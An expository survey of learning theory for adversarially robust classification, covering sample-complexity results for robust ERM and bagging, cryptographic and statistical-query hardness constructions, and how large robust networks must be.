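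When there are 3n images and only 2n of them occur, every proper learner that sees n examples runs into the same problem. For some choice of the 2n images, the learner's robust error is above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Montasser and colleagues combined the constructions for all values of n into a single class that still has v = 1, so no number of examples is enough for a proper learner.

An improper learner, which may output a classifier outside the class, can solve the small example by taking a majority vote of any three different classifiers from the class. The vote is +1 everywhere because no two of them output −1 at the same point.

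Montasser and colleagues proved that improper learning works for every class with a finite VC dimension and every perturbation set. Their learner runs RERM on many small subsets of the training data, each with on the order of v examples. It then combines the resulting classifiers into a vote by boosting, which repeatedly gives more weight to the cases that the current classifiers get wrong. The vote is correct on every allowed perturbation of every training example. Finally, the learner reduces the vote to about v* classifiers.

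Here v* is the dual VC dimension, which swaps the roles of inputs and classifiers. It is the size of the largest set of classifiers in the class for which every possible pattern of answers occurs on some input. It is at most 2^(v+1) − 1, and some classes reach this bound.

A vote of v* classifiers, each determined by about v examples, is determined by about v·v* examples. If so few examples determine a classifier that is correct on a much larger training set, it will probably be correct on new data too. The number of examples needed is therefore at most of order v·v*/α, up to logarithms. For a class with v = 10, v* can be 2,047, so this bound can be about 2,000 times the one for ordinary learning. For seven years, nobody knew whether such classes needed that many examples.

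*Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2022) made partial progress in between, in a setting where the learner also receives the unlabelled test inputs before it has to label them. Its robust error bound is linear in v, but the bound is relative to a more restrictive notion of the best achievable robust error.

### Voting removes the extra examples

In August 2026, Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, proved that the exponential factor is unnecessary. The algorithm is a version of bagging, a method Leo Breiman introduced in 1996:

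1. Pick a random number t between n/4 and n − 1, and keep the first t training examples.
2. Draw t examples from these at random, allowing repeats.
3. Run RERM on the drawn examples.
4. Repeat these steps about v* times and output the majority vote of the resulting classifiers.

If some classifier in the class makes no robust errors, the vote's robust error is of order v/n with high probability.

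The proof relies on a vote being harder to fool than a single classifier. Each RERM may have flaws near a large share of the test images, and the attacker can look for them after training. But to fool the vote, the attacker needs a single change that fools half of the classifiers at once.

Montasser fixes one change for each image, chosen to fool the largest possible share of the RERMs trained on random samples. This choice doesn't depend on any particular training sample, so the changed images follow a fixed distribution. Every RERM is correct on the changed versions of its own training images, because it is correct on all their allowed changes. On this distribution it is therefore an ordinary learner that fits its training set, and a recent bound for such learners implies that only a share of order v/n of images have a change that fools half of the RERMs. The classical bounds would add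 a logarithmic factor. The argument fails for a single RERM, because the most damaging change then depends on the training sample.

### Binomial bagging and its counting proof

In September, Hanneke and Shaeiri published an independent proof based on a variant they call binomial bagging. The learner runs RERM on all 2ⁿ subsets of the training set and takes a majority vote. This is the same as flipping a coin for each example to decide whether to keep it, and averaging over all possible outcomes.

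Their proof counts leave-one-out errors. Remove one training example, run binomial bagging on the rest, and check whether an attacker can make the vote get the removed example wrong. Let q be the number of examples for which the attacker succeeds. If some classifier in the class has no robust errors on the training set, then q is at most 60v, however large n is:

1. For each of the q examples, fix one change that fools the vote. Call the changed input a witness.
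2. Half of all subsets leave out a given example, and these are the ones that voted on it. At least half of them got the witness wrong, so at least a quarter of all 2ⁿ subsets produce a classifier that is wrong on that witness.
3. Averaged over all subsets, a classifier is therefore wrong on at least q/4 of the q witnesses. Since none can be wrong on more than q, at least 1/16 of the subsets must produce classifiers that are wrong on at least q/5 witnesses.
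4. A class with VC dimension v can't produce many different patterns of errors on q witnesses. Sauer's lemma, a standard result, limits the number to (eq/v)^v when q is at least v, where e ≈ 2.718. So at least one pattern with q/5 or more errors comes from at least 2ⁿ/(16(eq/v)^v) subsets.
5. If a subset contains an example, RERM classifies every allowed change of that example correctly, including the witness. All the subsets that produce this pattern must therefore leave out the same q/5 or more examples. Only a share 2^(−q/5) of all subsets do that.

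Comparing the last two steps gives:

$$2^{q/5} \;\leq\; 16\left(\frac{eq}{v}\right)^{v}$$

The left side grows exponentially in q and the right side grows only polynomially, so q can't be large. For example, with v = 1 and q = 60, the left side is 4,096 and the right side is about 2,600, which is a contradiction.

A left-out training example is statistically no different from a new test example, so the learner's average robust error is at most about 60v/n. To get a guarantee that holds with high probability, not just on average, Hanneke and Shaeiri run the procedure on many prefixes of the training sequence and take a vote of the results.

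The learner can run RERM on a random selection of subsets, since running it on all 2ⁿ is infeasible. For each length, it needs on the order of v* subsets, plus a logarithmic term. The runs don't depend on one another, so they can happen in parallel, which the 2019 boosting algorithm did not allow.

The counting proof relies on RERM making no errors on the examples it keeps, which fails if no classifier in the class is perfectly robust. In that case, Hanneke and Shaeiri don't round the vote at one half. They keep the share of classifiers that answer 1, average it over the different lengths, and use held-out examples to choose the cut-off between the two labels. If R* is the lowest robust error in the class and β is the allowed probability of failure, the learned classifier has a robust error of at most:

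$$R^{*} + C\left(\sqrt{\frac{R^{*}\,(v+\log(1/\beta))}{n}} \;+\; \frac{v+\log(1/\beta)}{n}\right)$$

C is a constant that doesn't depend on the class, the distribution or the perturbation set. To get within α of R*, the learner needs on the order of v/α examples if R* is zero, and at most on the order of v/α² otherwise. Montasser also covers nonzero R*, but with extra logarithmic factors. No learner can improve on the formula by more than a constant factor, because ordinary learning, the special case where the attacker can't change anything, already needs this many examples.

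| Learner | Examples needed, ignoring constants and logarithms | Runs of RERM |
|---|---|---|
| RERM alone | Can fail with any number | 1 |
| Boosting, Montasser and colleagues | v·v*/α | Order nᵛ |
| Bagging, Montasser | v/α | Order v* |
| Binomial bagging, Hanneke and Shaeiri | v/α | 2ⁿ per length, or order v* with random subsets |

The first row overstates the danger for digital images. For RERM to fail on a single class however many examples it gets, the attacker must have infinitely many possible changes, and digital images allow only finitely many. If the attacker has k options per image, a single run of RERM needs at most about log k times as many examples as ordinary learning, a result that Montasser credits to Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour. Montasser and colleagues showed that proper learners sometimes need this factor of log k. On CIFAR-10, each of the 3,072 values has up to 17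 options at the usual radius, so k is at most 17^3072, whose natural logarithm is about 8,700. That is an upper limit, and the true factor for photographs may be close to 1.

### More examples cannot replace runs of RERM

The number of examples no longer depends on the dual VC dimension, but the number of RERM runs still does. Montasser proved that this dependence is unavoidable for learners that can access the class only through the classifiers that RERM returns. For every v and every number of training examples, there are classes with v* = 2^(v+1) − 1 on which any such learner can fail if it runs RERM fewer than v* times. With probability at least 1/3, its robust error is above 20%, even though the class contains a perfectly robust classifier.

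The simplest case is v = 1, where v* = 3. Suppose the learner has run RERM twice and received classifiers f₁ and f₂, neither of which is the robust one. The construction includes two inputs, P and Q, with these answers:

| Classifier | Answer at P | Answer at Q |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | −1 | −1 |
| f₂ | +1 | +1 |
| Every other classifier, including the robust one | +1 | −1 |

Neither f₁ nor f₂ distinguishes P from Q, so no combination of them can either. If an attacker can move a test image to P when its label is +1 and to Q when its label is −1, the learner can only guess the label. A third classifier would remove the need to guess, because its output must match the robust classifier's, and a majority vote of the three would then be correct at both points.

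For larger v, any set of 2^(v+1) − 2 classifiers leaves a pair of inputs like this. The full construction contains many shuffled copies of the inputs, so a test image almost always falls in a copy that contains no training examples. More training examples don't help, because the construction can include enough copies for any training set size n.

In these classes, a modest training set contains enough information to identify a robust classifier, but finding that classifier takes many runs. With v = 10, on the order of 10/α examples are enough, while 2,046 runs of RERM may not be. Ordinary learning doesn't need many runs. Montasser cites recent work showing that a vote of three ordinary training runs gives the optimal error rate for any v. So robustness can require more computation without requiring more data, and in these classes more data can't replace the extra computation.

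However, the theorem measures computation only by the number of RERM runs, and a single exact run may itself be infeasible. It also covers only learners that treat RERM as a black box, and an algorithm that exploits the structure of the class might need far fewer runs. Finally, v* is exponential in v only for some classes. It is about equal to v for linear rules and polynomial in v for networks of threshold units.

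A learner that can only run ordinary training has a similar limitation. In *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro showed how to build a robust classifier by running any ordinary learner repeatedly. The number of runs grows with the logarithm of the number of allowed changes per example, and they proved that some dependence of this kind is unavoidable.

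### Why the Gaussian model still needs more examples

The 2026 theorems are compatible with the Gaussian model, where one example gives high standard accuracy but robustness needs about √d. The bounds based on v give the number of examples a learner needs to handle every distribution, including the worst. Schmidt and colleagues studied only one type of distribution, which is very easy for ordinary learning.

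Linear rules in 10,000 dimensions have v = 10,000. A learner that must work for every distribution therefore needs on the order of 10,000/α examples, with or without an attacker. On the Gaussian clouds, an ordinary learner needs one example and a robust learner needs on the order of 100. Both numbers are far below the worst-case requirement, so the gap between them is consistent with that requirement.

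On the distributions of Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the ordinary error fell like 1/n and the robust error like d/n, so an attack made an easy task about as hard as the worst case. This is consistent with the 2026 theorems, which imply that an attacker can remove the advantage of an easy distribution but can't raise the number of examples needed above the worst case for ordinary learning by more than a constant factor.

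Photographs are presumably an easy distribution for ordinary learning, since networks learn to classify them with far fewer examples than the worst-case bounds require. Learning to classify them robustly could therefore take many more examples than ordinary learning does, as in the Gaussian model.

Robust learning can still need more examples than ordinary learning on the same task, because the theorem compares the two at the same lowest achievable error, and an attack usually raises that error. Suppose the best classifier in a class has a standard error of zero and a robust error of 30%, and the learner wants to get within one percentage point of the best. The formula above then gives about 100v examples for ordinary learning and about 3,000v for robust learning. An ordinary task whose lowest achievable error is 30% would also need about 3,000v.

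### When the true label of the changed input counts

All the bounds so far use the original label after an attacker changes an input. Robust error can also be defined using the true label of the changed input. Under that definition, Gourdeau and colleagues proved that for rules on strings of d bits, no polynomial number of examples is enough to learn robustly under every distribution, even if the attacker can flip only one bit. The only exceptions are trivial classes, which contain either one rule or two rules that disagree on every input.

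In their simplest example, one of two rules is true. Either the label is always the first bit of the input, or it is always the second. The first two bits are always equal in the training distribution, so the learner can't tell from the data which rule is true, and both rules have perfect standard accuracy. An attacker who flips one of the two bits produces an input on which the rules disagree. Any classifier the learner outputs has robust error of at least 1/2 under one of the two rules.

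This doesn't contradict the 2026 theorems. If perturbed inputs keep their original labels, flipping one bit makes both rules wrong on every input, so the lowest robust error in the class is 100% and a guarantee of coming close to it is useless. The true-label definition guarantees that a perfect classifier exists, but it tests the learner on inputs that the training distribution may never produce.

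Milder distributions help only if the attacker can't flip too many bits. Gourdeau and colleagues considered the rules from the first section that output 1 only when every bit on some list is 1, and assumed that all strings are equally likely. They found that a polynomial number of examples is enough if the attacker can flip at most on the order of log d bits, but not if it can flip more.

Suppose the true rule gives a string the label 1 only if all 40 bits on its list are 1. A random string satisfies the rule with probability 2⁻⁴⁰, so a million training examples will almost certainly all have the label 0, and the learner can't tell from them which bits are on the list. But about half of those 40 bits are already 1 in a typical string, so an attacker who can flip 20 bits can reach a string with the true label 1 more than half of the time. If the list is short, examples with the label 1 are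 common enough for the learner to work out which bits are on it.

The learner lacks labels for unusual inputs, and more examples of the usual kind don't supply them. If the learner could ask for the label of any string, it would need only d questions. It would start from the string of all ones, set one bit at a time to 0, and check whether the label changes.

### Why the bounds give no usable number for large networks

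For the usual network designs, v grows at least in proportion to the number of parameters p. A network with ten million parameters therefore has v/α of around a billion for a target error of 1%, ignoring constants. This is 20,000 times the size of the CIFAR-10 training set. The same figure applies to ordinary learning, where it is far too high, since ordinary networks trained on CIFAR-10 reach high standard accuracy. The bound doesn't show how far below a billion the requirement for robustness is.

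The counting proof gives a constant factor of 60, which is probably much larger than necessary, and the constants in Montasser's proof multiply to a factor in the hundreds or more. A theorem that holds only up to a constant factor can't rule out an increase like the ninefold one in the Gaussian example, even in the worst case.

Nobody trains large networks the way the theorems assume, either. Adversarial training only approximates RERM, and it usually produces one network, while the guarantees apply to a vote of many. Montasser and colleagues left open whether there is a gap between proper and improper learning for the classes that neural networks represent. If there is, part of the robust error of adversarially trained networks could come from relying on a single network, and collecting more images would be an inefficient way to reduce it. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest combining adversarially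 trained networks with a method like binomial bagging to see whether robust accuracy on unseen images improves.

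## Tasks whose robust classifiers exist but are hard to find

The lower bound on runs of RERM covers only learners that treat RERM as a black box. Other theorems show that far more algorithms can fail to find a robust classifier, including, in some cases, every algorithm that runs in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input dimension d). Most of these theorems use a technique that Li's course notes present in its simplest form.

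### One coordinate that gives the label away

Each input has d + 1 coordinates and a label y, which is +1 or −1. The last coordinate equals εy, so it reveals the label. The other d coordinates come from a distribution D₊ if the label is +1 and from D₋ if it is −1. These two distributions have to meet three conditions:

- Inputs from D₊ and D₋ are almost always much more than 2ε apart.
- A learner with unlimited computation can work out from a polynomial number of examples which inputs belong to which distribution.
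- No efficient algorithm, even after seeing labelled examples, can tell which distribution a new input came from noticeably more often than a coin toss would.

Ordinary learning is easy here because the sign of the last coordinate is a perfect linear rule, which logistic regression finds quickly. A learner with unlimited computation can learn a robust classifier from few examples by ignoring the last coordinate and using the others.

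An efficient learner fails because the attacker can set the last coordinate to 0, which takes a change of exactly ε. If some efficient learner still classified the altered inputs better than chance, we could use it to tell D₊ from D₋. We would add the last coordinate to our labelled examples, train the learner, and give the resulting classifier a new input with a 0 at the end. The third condition rules this out.

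The attack uses no gradients and doesn't depend on the classifier. Adversarial training wouldn't help, because a network that learned to ignore the last coordinate would still do no better than chance.

This device turns any classification problem that is hard to learn into one that is easy to learn but hard to learn robustly. Finding a suitable D₊ and D₋ is the difficult part.

### Two distributions in a hidden subspace

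In May 2018, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn constructed such a pair for algorithms in the statistical query (SQ) model, in the first version of their paper. An SQ algorithm submits a function with values between 0 and 1 and receives the function's average over each class, with an error of up to τ. It has no access to individual examples. Gradient descent fits this model because the gradient of the training loss is an average over examples. Most other known learning algorithms fit it too. Answering T queries to precision τ with real data takes roughly T/τ² examples, so a single query at a precision of 0.01 takes about 10,000.

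To defeat SQ algorithms, the two classes must lie far apart and still have almost the same average for nearly every function. A simple example shows how distributions can be separated but have matching averages. Suppose one distribution on the line puts probability 1/2 on each of −1 and +1, and another puts 2/3 on 0 and 1/6 on each of −1.73 and +1.73 (the square roots of 3). Every point of the first is at least 0.73 from every point of the second. But both have the same first three moments (the averages of x, x² and x³) as the standard normal distribution, which are 0, 1 and 0. They first differ in the fourth moment, which is 1 for the first distribution and 3 for the second.

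With more points, the distributions can agree on more moments. Ten well-chosen points match the first 19 moments of the normal distribution, and eleven other points match the first 21. If m moments match, the gap between the two sets of points is at least of order 1/√m. Bubeck and colleagues also blur the points slightly, so both distributions cover the whole line.

They then choose k perpendicular directions at random in d-dimensional space. Along each one, inputs from one class follow the first distribution and inputs from the other class follow the second. In the remaining directions, both classes are plain normal noise. Anyone who knows the k directions can measure an input along each and check which set of points the measurements fall near. An attacker would have to change most of these measurements, so the classes are a distance of order √(k/m) apart.

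A learner that doesn't know the hidden directions can barely detect the difference between the classes. In 10,000 dimensions, a random direction typically overlaps with a hidden one by about 1/100. If the classes agree on 19 moments, they first differ along the hidden direction in the 20th, and along the random direction that difference is smaller by a factor of 100²⁰, or 10⁴⁰. Measuring an average to that precision would take around 10⁸⁰ examples. A query aimed at the right subspace would reveal the difference, but there are exponentially many nearly perpendicular subspaces, and the learner can test only a tiny share of them with each query.

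With the label-revealing coordinate added, the theorem has these parts:

- Almost all inputs have a Euclidean length of order √d.
- A learner can find an accurate linear rule in polynomial time.
- On the order of d examples are enough to identify a classifier with a robust error of about 1% at Euclidean radius M, where M can be any constant.
- An SQ algorithm needs exponentially many queries, at least 2 to some fixed power of d, to reach that robust error at any radius larger than the revealing coordinate. That coordinate can be as small as one likes.

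The last part holds even if every answer is accurate to within 2^(−d^c) for a small constant c. Averages over polynomially many examples are less precise than that, so the algorithm fails even with better statistics than any realistic dataset could give it.

In their 2019 version, Bubeck and colleagues state the theorem for a radius that grows slowly with d, as (log d)^0.49. In 3,072 dimensions this radius is about 2.8 and a typical input has length 55, but the theorem omits constants that could change the ratio. The result also holds for the ℓ∞ norm after a fixed mixing of the coordinates.

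A problem that is hard in the SQ model can still be easy for other algorithms. Learning which positions of a bit string determine its parity takes exponentially many statistical queries, but an algorithm that looks at individual examples can write each one as a linear equation and solve the system quickly. In 2018, the only exceptions Bubeck and colleagues knew of were systems of linear equations over finite fields, and their own task uses real numbers. Nearest-neighbour classification is also outside the SQ model, but they expect it to need exponentially many examples on their task, because the distances from a new input to the two classes have almost the same distribution.

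### Pseudorandom strings and a secret key

*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, November 2018) ruled out every polynomial-time algorithm, under an unproved assumption. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from truly random bits. Suppose the generator turns 500 bits into 1,000. One class contains its outputs, and the other contains strings of 1,000 random bits.

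A very robust classifier exists because the generator has at most 2⁵⁰⁰ outputs among 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. Consider the rule "answer *generator* if some output is within 50 flips of the input", against an attacker who can flip 50 bits:

1. The rule is always right about the generator's outputs, because flipping 50 bits leaves an output within 50 flips of itself.
2. The attacker can make the rule wrong about a random string only if the string started within 100 flips of an output.
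3. Fewer than 2⁴⁶⁹ strings are within 100 flips of any given output, so fewer than 2⁹⁶⁹ are that close to any output at all.
4. The chance that a random string is one of them is below 2⁻³¹, or about one in two billion.

This kind of rule can withstand a number of flips proportional to the length of the string. But applying it means searching through 2⁵⁰⁰ seeds, and by the definition of a pseudorandom generator, no efficient classifier does better than chance. Bubeck and colleagues noticed that their four explanations missed this case, and suggested changing the first to "no efficiently computable robust classifier exists". For everyday photographs, human vision is evidence against the amended version too, if brains count as efficient.

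Bubeck and colleagues used a generator with a trapdoor, a secret key that makes its outputs easy to recognise, so that an efficient classifier would be possible. Their generator, Blum–Blum–Shub, works with remainders after division by N = pq, where p and q are large primes. It starts from a square, repeatedly takes the square root that is itself a square, and outputs 1 if the root is odd and 0 if it is even. For example, if p = 7, q = 11 and the starting square is 4, the roots are 9, 25 and 16 (9² = 81, which leaves a remainder of 4 after division by 77), so the output is 1, 1, 0.

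Each string in the pseudorandom class contains the seed followed by the generator's output. Someone who knows the key, p and q, can take the roots, recompute the output and compare. With unlimited computation, the number of examples needed to identify the key is on the order of its length in bits. Without the key, the output looks random even to someone who can see the seed, if the quadratic residuosity assumption holds. This assumption says that no efficient algorithm without p and q can distinguish squares from non-squares that pass the easy tests for squares.

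The assumption still stands for ordinary computers as of early December 2026. A fast way to factor N would refute it, but *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (2026) lists no classical factoring method that runs in polynomial time. Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Google published a paper, generated by its AI system, that presents a proof of a faster guaranteed factoring time than the previous best, from 1992. That time is still slower than polynomial.

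Later that month, rumours spread that an AI lab had broken RSA, an encryption method that depends on factoring being hard. The rumours appear to have been false. According to The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*, no lab had publicly claimed to have broken RSA. A large quantum computer could factor in polynomial time using Shor's algorithm, so this task is hard only for learners without one.

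### Repairing the trapdoor task

In *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019) pointed out a flaw in the trapdoor task. The attacker can also flip bits of the seed, and a classifier with the key would then recompute the wrong output. The classifier could try undoing every possible set of flips, but a 1,000-bit string has about 166 million ways to flip three bits and around 10⁸⁵ ways to flip fifty. The key therefore gives an efficient classifier only against a constant number of flips.

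An error-correcting code solves the problem by adding redundant bits to a message so that a decoder can recover the message after many flips. If every string in the task is encoded this way, the classifier can decode first and then use the key, so it withstands flips in a constant share of the bits. Bubeck and colleagues acknowledged the flaw and the repair in their 2019 version.

Degwekar and colleagues also built a task on a weaker assumption, that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to invert, and they can be used to build a keyed function F whose output nobody can predict without the key. An input in the first class is an encoded pair (x, F(x)), where x is a random string. In the second class, the last bit of the pair is flipped. A classifier with the key can decode the pair and check that bit. Without the key, a classifier can only guess whether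 the bit is correct for a new x, so the task is hard to learn unless an extra coordinate reveals the label.

The third kind of task uses a random linear code and doesn't need a revealing coordinate. A linear code is a set of bit strings in which adding any two members bit by bit (with 1 + 1 = 0) gives another member. One class contains members of the code, called codewords, and the other contains codewords with every bit flipped. A learner can recover the whole code from the examples by solving linear equations. It can then classify ordinary inputs perfectly and generate new examples of both classes.

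If the attacker flips a small number of random bits, the learner still knows the code exactly but has to find out which class a damaged string came from. According to the learning parity with noise (LPN) assumption, no efficient algorithm can do this much better than chance. But whoever created the code can keep a key that lets an efficient algorithm do it. So even a perfect model of the data distribution isn't always enough to find an efficient robust classifier when one exists.

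| Task | Attack that an efficient classifier can withstand | Why no efficient learner finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden subspace | Euclidean radius up to about (log d)^0.49 | Proved, but only for SQ algorithms |
| Trapdoor generator with error correction | A constant share of the bits | Quadratic residuosity assumption |
| Keyed function with error correction | One eighth of the bits | One-way functions exist |
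| Random linear code | Of order √d flips | LPN assumption |

In the last task, a classifier with unlimited computation can withstand flips in about a tenth of the bits, far more than √d. Degwekar and colleagues conjecture that no key of reasonable length helps at that level, so that no efficient robust classifier exists. The explanation for adversarial examples on the same data can therefore depend on the strength of the attack.

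They also give a version of the code task that relies on learning with errors, a related problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that solves some lattice problems faster than earlier methods at very large sizes. However, The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* explains that the algorithm concerns "structured" lattices, and that three companion papers raised Anthropic's confidence in unstructured ones. The task from Degwekar and colleagues uses an unstructured random matrix, so the algorithm gives no reason to doubt that the task is hard.

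### Hard tasks would yield cryptography

Conversely, hard-to-learn tasks can be used to build cryptography. Suppose a task has an efficient robust classifier that no polynomial-time learner can find, and let the attacker alter inputs from both classes. The robust classifier still separates the altered classes almost entirely, but no efficient algorithm with access only to examples can tell them apart. Degwekar and colleagues use a known theorem to turn any such pair of distributions into a one-way function, which is enough for encryption with a shared secret key. If the task has certain further properties, it also gives a weak form of public-key encryption.

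Bubeck and colleagues would be very surprised if photographs of everyday objects contained a cryptographic scheme. They tentatively conclude that natural tasks with a robust classifier also have an efficient way to learn one, but that nobody has found this way yet. This is the fourth explanation on their list.

The argument is suggestive, but it doesn't prove that image classification is easy. Most cryptographers believe that one-way functions exist, so an image task could imply their existence without contradicting that belief. The conclusion depends on an intuition that useful hardness has to be designed and doesn't occur by accident in natural images. The converse also requires a strong form of hardness, in which a single efficient attack reduces every efficiently learned classifier to chance. The theorem wouldn't apply if photographs needed a different attack for each network, or if attacks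 lowered accuracy but not to chance.

Degwekar and colleagues require the attack to be efficient because adversarial examples that nobody can find do little harm. Limits on computation can therefore also protect a classifier. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) constructed a task and a classifier for it. An attacker with unlimited computation can fool this classifier, but no polynomial-time attacker can do so without breaking standard cryptography.

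### Cases with efficient robust learners

Averaging a few examples is an efficient way to learn robustly from the Gaussian clouds of Schmidt and colleagues. Much more general algorithms exist if the inputs follow a known, simple distribution. Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan give the most general so far in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026). They assume that inputs follow the standard normal distribution in d dimensions, but allow any labels. Learning without assumptions about the labels is called agnostic, and its goal is to do almost as well as the best classifier in some class.

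The class contains every classifier for which the probability that a random input lies within distance r of the decision boundary is at most Kr, for every r. A single linear rule meets this condition with K = 1. A rule that arbitrarily combines the answers of several linear rules needs K roughly proportional to the number of linear rules.

The standard method for agnostic learning fits a polynomial to the labels and classifies each input by whether the polynomial's value is above a threshold. The resulting classifier can be accurate but fragile. For example, the sign of a product of 100 coordinates changes whenever any one of them crosses zero. About 55% of random inputs have at least one of the 100 coordinates within 0.01 of zero, whereas only 0.8% are that close to zero in the single coordinate used by a one-coordinate rule.

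A natural remedy is to penalise the polynomial for how much its value can vary within distance r of each input. But finding a polynomial's maximum over a ball is NP-hard in the worst case, so this runs into the same obstacle as the inner maximum of adversarial training. Lange and colleagues avoid it with an extra variable a, which stands for the size of the attack:

1. Fit a polynomial Q(x, a) so that Q(x, 0) is close to the labels on average.
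2. Require that Q changes at least as fast with a as it does in any direction of x. Moving x by a distance of at most r while lowering a from r to 0 then can't increase Q. So Q(x, r) is an upper limit on every value of Q(·, 0) that the attacker can reach, and Q(x, −r) is a lower limit in the same way.
3. Keep the average gap between these two limits small, at most of order Kr.
4. Pick a random threshold between 0 and 1, and answer 1 when Q(x, 0) is above it. The attacker can change the answer only if the threshold falls between the two limits.

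The algorithm enforces the second step only on average, and smooths the polynomial to compensate. Each requirement is convex, so the fitting is tractable. The final classifier's ordinary error is within α of the best in the class, and the probability that an attack of size r changes its answer is at most of order Kr.

When Kr is no larger than about α, the running time is d to the power K²/α², ignoring logarithms in the exponent. This is polynomial in d for fixed K and α, but impractical. With d = 3,072, K = 1 and α = 0.1, it is around 10³⁴⁹ steps. However, SQ lower bounds suggest that learning this class takes about that long even without requiring robustness, so robustness adds very little computation in this setting.

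The hard tasks are consistent with this result because their inputs only resemble normal noise, and the difference carries the robust signal. Inputs that are exactly normal in every direction can't contain a signal hidden this way. Photographs are not normally distributed, so neither result shows which case they are closer to.

In 2025 Lange and Vasilyan gave a related robust learner for linear rules that works for a wider family of input distributions. Testable sanitization, a 2026 method from Lange and colleagues, makes no assumption about the distribution. It takes a classifier that is supposed to have a small boundary and either rejects or repairs it, but the guaranteed radius shrinks by a factor of √d, which is about 55 for CIFAR-10.

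### Are photographs anything like these tasks?

Li's notes describe the hard distributions as "quite pathological" and the computational explanation as essentially impossible to check. Bubeck and colleagues concede much of this. They call hardness for natural distributions the most important open question for their thesis, and add that there is no agreed definition of a natural distribution of images.

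Their case rests on theorems and on the record of failed defences. The theorems prove that a task can be easy to learn and robustly solvable from few examples, even though no algorithm of the kind used to train networks can learn to solve it robustly. The researchers also noted in 2019 that the network of Mądry and colleagues was still the most robust on CIFAR-10 after a year of attempts to improve on it. Intractability would explain that lack of progress, but later networks have done considerably better.

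CIFAR-10 also differs from these tasks in how well efficient learners do under attack. On the hard tasks, none does noticeably better than chance, but the network of Mądry and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 45.8% on CIFAR-10 under PGD, where chance is 10%. Gradient descent therefore learns a good part of the robust signal in photographs, so the theorems can't describe the task as a whole. The rest of the signal could still be intractable, but none of the theorems addresses a task that is partly learnable in this way.

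Another difficulty is that the theorems describe how computation grows with d, while a photograph has a fixed size. A task that is intractable for large d can be trivial at the size of a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 dimensions. In the random-code task constructed by Degwekar and colleagues, the attacker flips √d/10 bits, which is five or six bits at that size. About 384 correct bits are enough to reconstruct a codeword of 3,072 bits. If a learner picked 384 positions at random, the attacker would have flipped none of them about half of the time.

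The objection that nobody can test the explanation is mostly right, but the explanation would be harder to confirm than to refute. An algorithm that learned to classify photographs robustly in reasonable time would refute it. Failed attempts to find one can't confirm it, because the right algorithm may exist but not have been found yet. Confirming it would take a proof that classifying photographs robustly is at least as hard as some problem already believed to be intractable, and such a proof needs a mathematical definition of a photograph.

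## How large a robust network must be

The hard tasks in the previous section have small robust classifiers, but no efficient learner can find them. Another possibility is that a robust classifier might be too complicated for the network people are training. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) treats this as a separate explanation.

### Simple rules that are accurate but not robust

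Nakkiran's first example is a version of the Bernoulli model in which each coordinate, +1 or −1, matches the label only 51% of the time. The attacker can change each coordinate by up to 1/2. The simple classifiers here add up some of the coordinates and answer with the sign of the total:

| Rule | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Read 1 coordinate | 51% | 51% |
| Add up 9 coordinates | 52.5% | 10% |
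| Add up 100,000 coordinates | nearly 100% | nearly 0% |
| Round 100,000 coordinates to ±1, then add them up | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

Among linear rules, using more coordinates increases standard accuracy but reduces robustness. Networks trained on photographs show a similar trade-off, and some researchers have argued that the task itself makes it unavoidable. In this example, the trade-off comes entirely from the restriction to linear rules, since rounding removes it.

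Rounding is only a small complication, so Nakkiran also constructed a task in which the robust classifier is exponentially more complex. Each input consists of a string z of random bits and a coordinate that reveals the label, like the one in the previous section. The label is g(z), where g is a fixed function. Once an attacker erases the revealing coordinate, the classifier has to compute g(z) from the bits.

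If g is a random function of 100 bits, it amounts to a table of 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) unrelated entries. A counting argument shows that, for almost every such table, a network needs more than 10²⁶ bits of parameters to get even 51% of the entries right, however much data and computation go into training it.

A short secret key made robust classification easy in the previous section's cryptographic tasks, but nothing makes it easy here. Nakkiran concedes that such a function is unlikely to appear in nature. A more realistic g would only have to be too hard for networks of current size. Nobody has shown that recognising a cat in a slightly changed image is that hard.

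### Fitting the training set robustly

In *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) distinguished the network size needed to resist attacks on training inputs from the size needed to resist attacks on unseen inputs. They studied ReLU networks, which alternate linear steps with the function max(0, t).

About nd non-zero parameters, up to logarithmic factors, are enough for a network to be robust on n training inputs of dimension d, provided that the perturbation radius is less than a quarter of the smallest distance between two inputs with different labels. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million.

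Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, worked out how the number of parameters a robust network needs depends on the radius, the largest change an attacker can make, measured by Euclidean length. Let ρ be the radius divided by half the smallest distance between differently labelled training inputs. No continuous classifier can fit the data robustly once ρ reaches 1. If ρ is at most 1/(5n√d), for n training inputs of dimension d, a robust fit needs no more parameters than an ordinary one. On the order of √n are enough for either, plus the d weights that any network needs to read its input. For CIFAR-10 this covers only values of ρ below about 0.00000007, which are far too small to matter.

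Kim and colleagues constructed a data set on which the first layer of a robust network needs at least ρ²d units if n is larger than d. At ρ = 1/2 and d = 3,072, that is 768 units with 2.4 million weights, compared with a few thousand parameters for an ordinary fit. This is a worst case, and a real data set may need fewer units.

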